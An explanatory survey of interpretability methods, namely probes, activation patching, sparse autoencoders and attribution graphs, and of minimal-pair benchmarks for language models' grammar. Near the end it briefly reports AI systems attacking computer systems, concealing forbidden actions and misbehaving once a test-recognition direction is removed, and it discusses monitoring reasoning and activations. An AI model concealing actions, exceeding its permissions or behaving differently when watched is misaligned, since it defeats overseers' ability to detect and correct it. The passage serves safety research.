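Some researchers now design controls to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover an answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis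 beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for subject number could shuffle the labels among fragments that end in the same noun, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet".

### Swapping activations between two sentences

Even a highly selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Activation patching addresses this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and stores the vector at "cabinet" after the third layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", substitutes the stored vector at the same place, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the stored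 vector contained information that determines the verb's form.

*CausalGym* measures the change with a log odds-ratio. P stands for the probabilities before the swap and P′ for those after it:

effect = log [ P(is) / P(are) × P′(are) / P′(is) ]

If the swap raises the probability of "are" from 1/32 to 1/4 and lowers that of "is" from 1/4 to 1/16, the odds change from 8 to 1 for "is" to 4 to 1 for "are". The odds of "are" over "is" have therefore risen by a factor of 8 × 4 = 32, and the swap's score is the natural logarithm of 32, about 3.5. A swap with no effect scores 0.

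The result depends on where the researcher makes the swap. Before the first layer, swapping the vector at "key" is the same as typing "keys", so it has to work. Swapping the vector at "cabinet" before the first layer does nothing, because both sentences have the same word there. In later layers, swapping the vector at "cabinet" has an effect once attention heads have copied information about the subject into it. Researchers can map the route the information takes by trying the swap at every position in every layer.

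A swap of the whole vector is crude, however. The vector at "cabinet" may also carry other traces of the word "keys" and predictions about the rest of the sentence, and the researcher has moved them all together. Distributed alignment search narrows this down to one direction, or a few. If a is a direction of length 1, b is the vector from the sentence that the model is processing (the base) and s is the vector from the other sentence (the source), the method replaces b with

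b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a

The product b·a measures how far the base vector extends along the direction a, and s·a does the same for the source vector. The formula replaces the base's value with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. With b = (2, 1), s = (0, 5) and a = (0.6, 0.8), b·a is 2 and s·a is 4. The new vector is (2, 1) + (4 − 2) × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6), which has the source's value of 4 along a.

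To find the direction, researchers start with a random one and keep the model's weights fixed. They make the swap in many pairs of sentences and adjust the direction until the model gives a high probability to the verb that fits the source. *CausalGym* used 400 pairs for training and another 100 for testing. The same formula works with directions found by other methods, including the weights of a linear probe, so the benchmark could compare the methods on 29 linguistic tasks.

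| How researchers chose the direction | Pythia-70M: effect | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Pythia-1B: effect | Pythia-1B: selectivity | Pythia-6.9B: effect | Pythia-6.9B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 7.60 | 2.87 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 2.70 | 2.86 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.12 | 2.15 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
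| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Distributed alignment search had by far the largest effects, but it is trained directly on the output, so it might force an output instead of finding a mechanism. Wu and colleagues had earlier obtained substantial effects with a variant of the method even in a randomly initialised model. *CausalGym* therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control. In a task on pronouns, for example, it replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and trained a direction to switch between those two words. A character's gender is unrelated to either word, so any success comes from the method. Selectivity here is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this arbitrary one.

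By that measure most of the advantage disappears, and in the two larger models in the table the linear probe does better. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because the swap sometimes pushes the model away from the arbitrary word. This counts in favour of simple probes, which are trained without access to the model's output but still find directions that influence it. Random directions have almost no influence.

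A trained direction can also change the output by activating a part of the network that the model does not normally use for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* credits Makelov and colleagues with showing this in 2023. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the model say "are" if it were 1, but it is always 0 in sentences of this kind. The base, a singular sentence, is then (−1, 0), and the source, a plural one, is (1, 0). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with the source's turns the base into (0, 1), and the model says "are". The direction correlates with number, changes the verb and generalises to new sentences, even though the model never used the first entry and the second carried no information about number before the intervention.

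Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural components that had no effect on the verb, which suggests that the unused entry is plausible. In this example, swapping each entry separately would expose the error, since neither swap would change the verb. But a real model has thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance which directions to separate.

### Sparse autoencoders

With probes and patching, researchers have to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list what is in the activations without being told. It is a small network that receives a vector x, computes a strength f for each of a large number of features, and rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

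x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In the classic version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which cannot be negative:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The penalty forces the autoencoder to represent each vector with few features. For "keys", the features might include one for plural nouns, one for small household objects and one for words after "The". Researchers infer these labels afterwards from the texts in which each feature is active. The approach assumes superposition, which Cammarata disputes for neurons.

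The penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features and can make it omit weak ones. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The total loss is then lowest if the autoencoder records a feature of strength 2 as 1.75 and a feature of strength 0.2 as 0, even if later layers use the weaker feature. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, which stops the shrinking but still leaves out weaker features once the limit is reached.

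An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model label them and then score the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores mean the autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the model's running vector has entries (32,768 features for Pythia-70M), and at most 32 could be active at a token.

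For 100 features from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the smaller models showed a clearer difference. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that two instances of "keys" had unrelated vectors.

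Part of the explanation is that a network with random weights still turns "keys" into similar vectors each time, and these differ from the vectors for other words. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for "keys", and a language model can describe it accurately, although the network has learned nothing about keys or plurals. Heap and colleagues found that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. For grammatical number, a feature that responds to "keys", "children" and "mice" would be better evidence than one that responds only to "keys", even if both had excellent labels.

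Heap and colleagues' experiment with random copies undermines any argument that uses a convincingly labelled autoencoder feature as evidence that a model represents plurality. It does not show that the features of trained models are meaningless, since removing Solinsky and Pakhomov's plural features changed the verbs.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how the model gets from "keys" to "are". Researchers could try to read this from the weights that connect features, but *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this would be hard even with a perfect list. Features overlap in the running vector, so a feature for plural subjects could have a strong connection to a feature for spices even if the two never occur together and the connection serves no purpose.

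Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid part of this problem by studying one prompt at a time. Their method has two stages. They first train a replacement model, in which a more interpretable network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for all the feed-forward parts. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same vector that it receives. The transcoder instead reads the running vector before a layer's feed-forward part and predicts what the feed-forward parts of that layer and all later ones will add. Its loss has the same two parts as an autoencoder's, an error term summed over the layers and a penalty on active features:

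loss = sum over layers of ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here y is the real output of a feed-forward part and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, to which features from earlier layers also contribute. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million features. The largest for a smaller, 18-layer research model had 10 million, and the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

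The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, so in the second stage the team builds a local replacement model for one prompt. The team adds back the transcoder's errors as separate terms and fixes the attention proportions and the rescaling of the vectors at their values in the original run. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. With the attention proportions and rescaling fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its own strength multiplied by a weight, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input.

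Suppose a feature at "cabinet" promotes plural verbs. A feature for plural subjects has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for singular nouns has a strength of 2 and a weight of −0.3, so it contributes −0.6. An error term contributes another 0.4, but nobody can tell what it consists of. The total is 1.8, and the graph shows each contribution as an arrow.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. An algorithm removes the least important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features by hand before drawing the simple diagrams that appear in papers.

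Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme before it began the second line rather than looking for one at the end. When the team suppressed these features in the original model and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The team found such planned words in about half of the poems it examined.

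The experiment on the original model is essential because a graph describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs provide hypotheses about the original. Their interventions guarantee some of the effects that a graph predicts on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and according to the paper, even in those cases the discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is subjective and dates from March 2025, but few research groups have published a success rate.

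For questions about grammar, the fixed attention proportions may be the most serious limitation, because the hard part of subject-verb agreement is choosing the right noun. A graph can show that information about "keys" reached "cabinet", but not why the attention head attended to "keys" and ignored other words. *Circuit Tracing* has an example with the same gap. The prompt gives the name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of an invented acronym for it, which the model completes with "DAG". The graph traces each of these three letters back to its word, but "National" hardly appears in it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the main role of "National" is to influence attention, which the graph leaves out.

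### Several explanations for one network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which identified parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a language model. It runs a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews and compares many combinations of the model's activations with the sentiment of the sentences. Some correlate with sentiment at the usual 5 per cent threshold, as expected, since 500 comparisons produce about 25 such results by chance. A probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance.

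A standard correction removes the false correlations. The paper's main objection is harder to fix. In many cases, it argues, the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well, and the method simply reports one of them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations determine it uniquely. To apply this idea to neural networks, the paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the results of experiments on the network. The error of an explanation e is

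L(e) = average over experiments q of D(actual result of q, result that e predicts for q)

where D measures how far apart the two results are. The researcher has to choose the experiments, the kinds of explanation to consider and the measure D. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, leaving aside trivial differences such as a rotation of the vectors.

A simplified case shows how this can fail. Suppose two attention heads both copy the plural from "keys" to "cabinet", and either one is enough to produce "are". One researcher keeps only head 1, removes everything else that might carry number, and still gets "are". Another does the same with head 2. Each has found a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and cannot be made any smaller, and each could publish a different explanation of agreement. Swapping the heads' outputs between singular and plural sentences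 settles the matter:

| Source of head 1's output | Source of head 2's output | Verb the model produces | Prediction if head 1 decides | Prediction if head 2 decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence | Plural sentence | are | are | are |
| Plural sentence | Singular sentence | are | are | is |
| Singular sentence | Plural sentence | are | is | are |
| Singular sentence | Singular sentence | is | is | is |

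Each explanation fails to fit one of the four cases, and only "either head is enough" fits them all. The paper calls this problem overdetermination and recommends more varied experiments, especially swaps. The backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that it arises in practice.

Probes and autoencoders are underspecified, meaning that many different patterns fit the recorded activations equally well. The paper therefore recommends limiting the kinds of explanation a method can produce, for example by allowing only simple probes. It also considers behavioural tests underspecified because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, a problem that direct inspection reduces but does not remove.

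The most practical of the proposed remedies is to run the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism. If a probe for subject number does better on the trained model than on each of 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Other comparisons need less computation, such as shuffling the labels or giving only some of the layers random weights. The paper also recommends that researchers report how much their results vary between datasets and random seeds. If several explanations survive, it recommends publishing all of them.

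*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers have selected for both accuracy and small size, though it partly accepts the argument that scientists routinely choose the simplest of several equally good explanations. In the example of the two heads, the wrong explanations are equally simple, and both are simpler than the right one. Even if a network does implement one particular algorithm, as some hold, researchers who want to recover it still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

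The objection weakens some claims more than others. Schiffman found that reversing one direction turns "is" into "are", and that would still be true if a second direction had the same effect. But finding a second direction would refute a claim to have found the algorithm for agreement, because that claim implies that the alternatives are wrong. Most of the secure results about grammar inside language models are modest ones like Schiffman's.

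### Two laboratories narrow their aims

Similar doubts about complete explanations have influenced what the large laboratories work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field had produced useful results from a very incomplete understanding of models, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. They did not rule out that it could work with more time, or ask others to stop pursuing it.

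One reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Its results improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be trustworthy. The team learned more when it used autoencoders for specific tasks. For example, it had expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

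The team now judges its methods by such tasks and begins with the simplest method that might work, such as a prompt or a linear probe. Its leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests but was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concluded that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods.

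Some readers of the announcement disagreed. One argued that scientific breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before he developed it. This is a fair warning against applying the new standard to all research, but it does not address the team's complaint that the old measurements could not show whether autoencoder research was making progress.

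Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly sought a complete account of the mechanisms in neural networks, built from interpretable parts and the connections between them. Over the previous year it had moved towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of detail.

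One reason to inspect models directly is that AI systems, including Claude, have seriously misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems and trying to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what prompted it to act. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect it.

Another reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to its decisions. Developers can watch for problems by reading what a model writes as it works, but this fails if more of the work happens only in its activations. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore considers it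 more urgent to develop monitors that read activations directly.

One of the team's newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. For each layer, it calculates how small changes in that layer's activations would affect later activations, then averages the results over many tokens. Some tokens give very noisy results that spoil the average. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that sorts the activations into clusters and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original version did. They asked readers to treat the result like preliminary findings a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

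## How a test is built to isolate one grammatical ability

A behavioural test requires none of these tools and works on any model that assigns probabilities to text. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, ran the same sentences through seven models, whose training data ranged from 8.6 million tokens of conversation with children to 402 billion tokens of general text. A probing classifier would have needed separate training for each model. A behavioural test also needs no theory of the model's internals, because researchers can check whether the model gets a verb right without knowing how it encodes number.

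People can take the same tests. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) showed people both sentences in a minimal pair, asked which was more acceptable, and compared their errors with the models'. Reading times allow a finer comparison. In "The woman brought a sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", "brought" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "tripped". In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues found that GPT-2's surprisal and people's reading times both rose sharply at that word.

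A model's general skill at predicting text, usually measured by perplexity, is a poor substitute for such tests. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits. The invented figures for "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" came to 33 bits for nine words, a perplexity of about 13. Replacing "are" with "is" raised the total to 36 bits and the perplexity to 16. In ordinary text, few verbs follow a misleading noun, so such errors barely affect the average. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained several kinds of network on the same newspaper text. One kind, which also learned from parse trees, had a worse perplexity than an ordinary network at all four sizes of training set but did better on 34 sets of grammatical tests.

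### Building a test of agreement

Agreement suits this method because the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence can differ in a single word, and the words before it determine which form is right. To build a test, a researcher can write a template:

The [noun 1] to the [noun 2] [is/are] [adjective].

Suppose the first noun is "key" or "door", the second is "cabinet", "cupboard", "safe", "wardrobe" or "garage", and the adjective is "old", "new", "heavy" or "dirty". That gives 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 combinations. Each noun can be singular or plural, so each combination has four versions, making 160 minimal pairs. Marvin and Linzen used templates of this kind to generate about 350,000 pairs. They wrote separate templates for living and non-living subjects to avoid sentences such as "the apple laughs".

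Researchers call the second noun an attractor if its number differs from the subject's. Without attractors, a model could choose the right verb by matching the number of the nearest noun. The table shows how well this shortcut and three others would work on the template.

| Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Copy the nearest noun's number | Copy the first noun's number | Always choose "is" | Choose "are" if any noun is plural |
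|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | right | right | right | right |
| The key to the cabinets | is | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | right | right | wrong | right |
| Share correct | | 50% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

A model that always matched the verb to the first noun would get a perfect score on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", so the test needs another construction. That shortcut fails in "The bankers knew the officer smiles", where "smiles" agrees with the second noun. Matching the nearest noun works there but fails in "The keys to the cabinet are". Both shortcuts fail in "The farmer that the parents love swims", because "love" agrees with the nearest noun, "parents", and "swims" agrees with the first, "farmer".

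The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ only in the verb. A rare word before the verb, such as "sarcophagus", therefore adds the same surprisal to both. The researcher can compare the probabilities of the whole sentences or only those of the two verb forms. Comparing whole sentences also includes the words after the verb, whose probabilities may depend on the verb form.

The usual scoring rule counts a pair as correct if the grammatical version is more probable by any margin:

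accuracy = (pairs with P(grammatical) > P(ungrammatical)) / (all pairs)

Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, and a guesser would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right about 2 per cent of the time. With 160 pairs such luck would be much rarer if the pairs were independent, but they are not, because the same few words recur throughout. Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, and it got 94 per cent of the simplest sentences right. It was always right with "is" and "are", but only 60 per cent of the time with "swims". The template above uses only "is" and "are" and would have missed this difference. Wilcox and colleagues found a larger gap in GPT-2. In sentences with a misleading noun, it was right 89 per cent of the time when the correct reflexive pronoun was "himself" and 21 per cent when it was "herself".

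An average over the four combinations of singular and plural nouns can also mislead. On sentences like the one about the farmer, with the main verb as the target, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM scored 50 per cent overall. Guessing would give about the same score on every combination, but the LSTM scored 83 per cent when both nouns were singular and 18 per cent when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun. It tended to choose singular verbs, and attractors increased its errors.

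Human accuracy is a more realistic standard than a perfect score. When a prepositional phrase came between subject and verb, as in the sentence about the keys, people chose the right verb in 85 per cent of the pairs. The LSTM was right in 57 per cent.

### From Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP

The first tests of this kind used real text, such as the Wikipedia sentences in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), by Tal Linzen and colleagues. They compared a language model, trained to predict the next word, with a network trained specifically to predict the verb's number. The second network erred in 0.83 per cent of cases, about an eighth of the language model's rate. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

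Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained networks only to predict words, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, and tested them on agreement over long distances. They also dealt with a shortcut in real sentences, where a model can sometimes identify the subject from meaning alone. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park", an example from *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), the next word could be "bark" or "barks", and a model could identify "dogs" as the subject because parks do not bark.

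Gulordava and colleagues therefore replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type. The sentence about the dogs might become "The ideas rowing in the lamp economy", where neither noun names something likely to bark. Marvin and Linzen report that the networks scored 81 per cent on the original English sentences and 74 per cent on the nonsense ones. Meaning and familiar phrases therefore helped a little, but the networks could mostly do the task without them. In Italian, the networks did nearly as well as native speakers. However, a model can still copy the number of the first noun in a nonsense sentence, and *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that other researchers suspected the networks of doing this.

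Marvin and Linzen's templates made it possible to test this suspicion. The templates also produced harder sentences than most in real text, where complicated constructions are rare. Marvin and Linzen compared their LSTM with people and with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it using counts of word sequences.

| Construction | Example, with the tested verb in italics | LSTM | 5-gram model | People |
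|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The author *laughs* | 94% | 79% | 96% |
| Clause after another verb | The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 99% | 79% | 93% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 57% | 50% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84% | 50% | 78% |

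The LSTM's 99 per cent on the sentences about the bankers shows that it did not simply copy the number of the first noun. It did well when the noun nearest the verb was the subject and badly when another noun came between the subject and the verb, so it seems to have relied heavily on proximity. People, by contrast, made slightly more errors on the verb in a relative clause, which came right after its own subject, than on the distant main verb, perhaps because they confused the two subjects.

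In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues extended the method to much more of English grammar with BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each and covers 12 grammatical phenomena. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that, to measure human performance, 20 paid participants each judged five pairs from every set, 335 in all, whereas a model judges all 67,000. Individuals agreed with the benchmark about 90 per cent of the time, and their combined judgements agreed with it 96 per cent of the time. Bazin and colleagues suggest that 96 per cent might be the more accurate standard.

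The recent scores come from the BabyLM challenge and related work, in which researchers train small models on about as many words as a child hears. The best model, GPT-BERT, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. A GPT-2 model, trained only to predict the next word, scored 75 per cent after 100 million words. On PoSH-Bench, a newer benchmark of rarer constructions, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after training on 10 million words and did little better than chance at forming questions. Large commercial models train on trillions of words, so these scores don't indicate those models' abilities.

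Researchers have built similar benchmarks for other languages, including German, Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Turkish and Irish. MultiBLiMP, from 2025, covers agreement in 101 languages. Many languages express with word endings what English expresses with word order, which requires a different kind of test. In Georgian, the subject "child" is *bavshvi* in "The child draws a picture" but *bavshvma* in "The child drew a picture". *Bavshvma* is in the ergative case, which marks the subject of a past-tense verb that has an object.

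In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, Gallagher and Heyer (2026) searched a collection of grammatically annotated sentences for constructions that require a particular case. They also put the same noun into two wrong cases, and a model passed the test if it gave the right form a higher probability than either wrong one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. They made 370 tests and ran them on seven small models.

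The ergative was the hardest case overall. Multilingual BERT chose it correctly in 8 per cent of tests, far below chance, but chose the right form for the objects of similar sentences in 98 per cent. Those objects take the nominative, which appeared 11,438 times in the annotated collection, compared with 475 for the ergative. A model that always picked the most common form would score 100 per cent on the nominative and 0 per cent on the ergative, which is close to BERT's results. The largest model, mGPT-ka, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the ergative correctly in 84 per cent of tests.

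The Georgian tests also show that a model's score can depend heavily on whether the test compares words or sentences. The verb determines the noun's case but often comes last, so a model that reads from left to right has to predict the noun's form before it reaches the verb. Gallagher and Heyer therefore compared whole sentences for such models. For models that use the text on both sides of a gap, they could also compare only the forms of the noun. On one set of subjects, a BERT model trained only on Georgian scored 100 per cent when they compared the nouns and 54 per cent when they compared the sentences.

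### Crossing fillers with gaps

Unlike agreement, which concerns the form of a word that is present, some grammatical rules concern words that are missing. In "I remember what the nurse should administer to the patient", the object of "administer" is missing from its usual place, and "what" stands for it. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty place the gap, and the relationship between them a filler-gap dependency. The filler and the gap must occur together, with the filler first.

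This rule is harder to test with a single pair because a sentence with a gap and one without it continue with different words after the verb. "To the patient" might be more probable than "the new medicine" for reasons that have nothing to do with gaps. Researchers therefore cross two choices, "what" or "that" and gap or no gap, and measure the surprisal of the words right after "administer". With invented figures in bits, the four sentences might give:

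| | Gap: "to the patient" | No gap: "the new medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| I remember **what** the nurse should administer … | 6 | 14 |
| I remember **that** the nurse should administer … | 13 | 9 |

Replacing "that" with "what" should make the gap less surprising and the full object more surprising. The interaction adds the two effects:

interaction = [S(that, gap) − S(what, gap)] + [S(what, no gap) − S(that, no gap)]

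Here the interaction is (13 − 6) + (14 − 9) = 12 bits. It measures only how the filler and the gap depend on each other. If the researcher replaced "the new medicine" with something 10 bits rarer, both figures in that column would rise by 10 and the interaction would still be 12. It would also stay at 12 if the model found everything after "what" 3 bits more surprising.

Wilcox and colleagues explain what the difference in a column measures. "To the patient" can hardly follow "administer" directly unless there is a gap, so its surprisal has approximately two parts:

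S(words | context) ≈ S(words | gap, context) + S(gap | context)

Once a gap is given, changing "that" to "what" should hardly affect how likely the words are. If their surprisal is then 5 bits in both sentences, the gap itself has a surprisal of 8 bits after "that" and 1 bit after "what", so the model gives it probabilities of 1/256 and 1/2. This arithmetic uses only the model's outputs and doesn't show how the model computes them, which causal experiments on its activations can investigate.

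GPT-2 did very well on the basic test. The filler "what" made the gap less surprising in 95.8 per cent of the sentence sets and the full object more surprising in all of them. A 5-gram model could not have produced these results, because it predicts each word from only the previous four, and four words separate "what" from the critical region. Its figures in the two rows would be identical, and the interaction would be zero.

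Lan and colleagues note that a model could still pass the test by learning only that "who" makes gaps more likely anywhere in the sentence, without regard to structure. But English does not allow gaps everywhere. "I know who the nurse admitted the patient after inspecting yesterday" is ungrammatical because the gap after "inspecting" is inside an adverbial clause. Linguists call such structures islands because a filler outside them cannot connect to a gap inside. If a model has learned this restriction, the filler should have little or no effect on the surprisal of a gap within an island. Wilcox and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-2's expectation of a gap fell inside eight kinds of island.

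### Harder gaps and a disputed failure

Some gaps inside islands become acceptable if the sentence has another gap elsewhere. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "talking to" is inside the subject, which is an island. Removing "you" creates a second gap after "annoy" and makes the sentence grammatical. It then means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that person. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" a parasitic gap because it depends on the one after "annoy". Similarly, in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", both halves joined by "and" must have a gap, which linguists call across-the-board movement.

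Lan and colleagues chose these constructions to examine the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that children acquire rules that the language they hear does not justify, so some of their knowledge must be innate. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had argued that neural networks undermine this argument because they learn ordinary gaps and islands from text alone. If the networks also learned parasitic gaps from a realistic amount of text, the argument would lose one of its better examples.

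The study used 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. In a direct comparison, a model succeeded if it assigned lower surprisal to "soon" than to "you" after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy". GPT-3 did so in 40.9 per cent of the sets for parasitic gaps and 71.6 per cent of those for across-the-board movement. The best scores among the other six models were 18.1 and 30.1 per cent. The two-by-two test was more lenient, since it required only a positive interaction, and nearly all the models did better on it. But only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well, and each was trained on more text than a person would encounter in a hundred lifetimes.

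The researchers then checked whether the fault lay in the training data or in the networks. They added 200 simpler grammatical sentences of these types to the text of Wikipedia and retrained one of the models. Its success rate on the two-by-two test rose from 14.4 to 65.5 per cent for parasitic gaps and from 56.7 to 97.2 per cent for across-the-board movement. The network could evidently learn much more than it had from the original text. Lan and colleagues regard this as only tentative support for the poverty argument, because the original text might contain other evidence that a better learner could use.

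Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, questioned the test itself. They published GPT-2's surprisals for one of the original items, "I know who Bob's talking to is about to bother soon", and its three variants:

| | Gap: "soon" | No gap: "you" |
|---|---|---|
| who | 22.98 | 4.14 |
| that | 23.34 | 5.77 |

The direct comparison fails by almost 19 bits, largely because "you" is much more common than "soon". Across all the items, the average difference between words of these two kinds was about 11.5 bits, so a model could know the rule and still fail nearly every time. The interaction avoids this problem, but this item fails that test too, at (23.34 − 22.98) + (4.14 − 5.77) = −1.27 bits. "Who" made the gap slightly less surprising, as it should, but it also made "you" less surprising. The two rows also differ after "talking to", where the sentences with "that"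 have a name and those with "who" have a gap.

A companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* by Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), found faults in the sentences. For instance, "John's talking to" could mean "John is talking to", which would change the structure. The researchers removed the sentences with this ambiguity, used another language model, Gemini 2.5, to write new ones such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", and checked these by hand.

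| Sentences given to GPT-2 | Sets | Direct comparison correct | Positive interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
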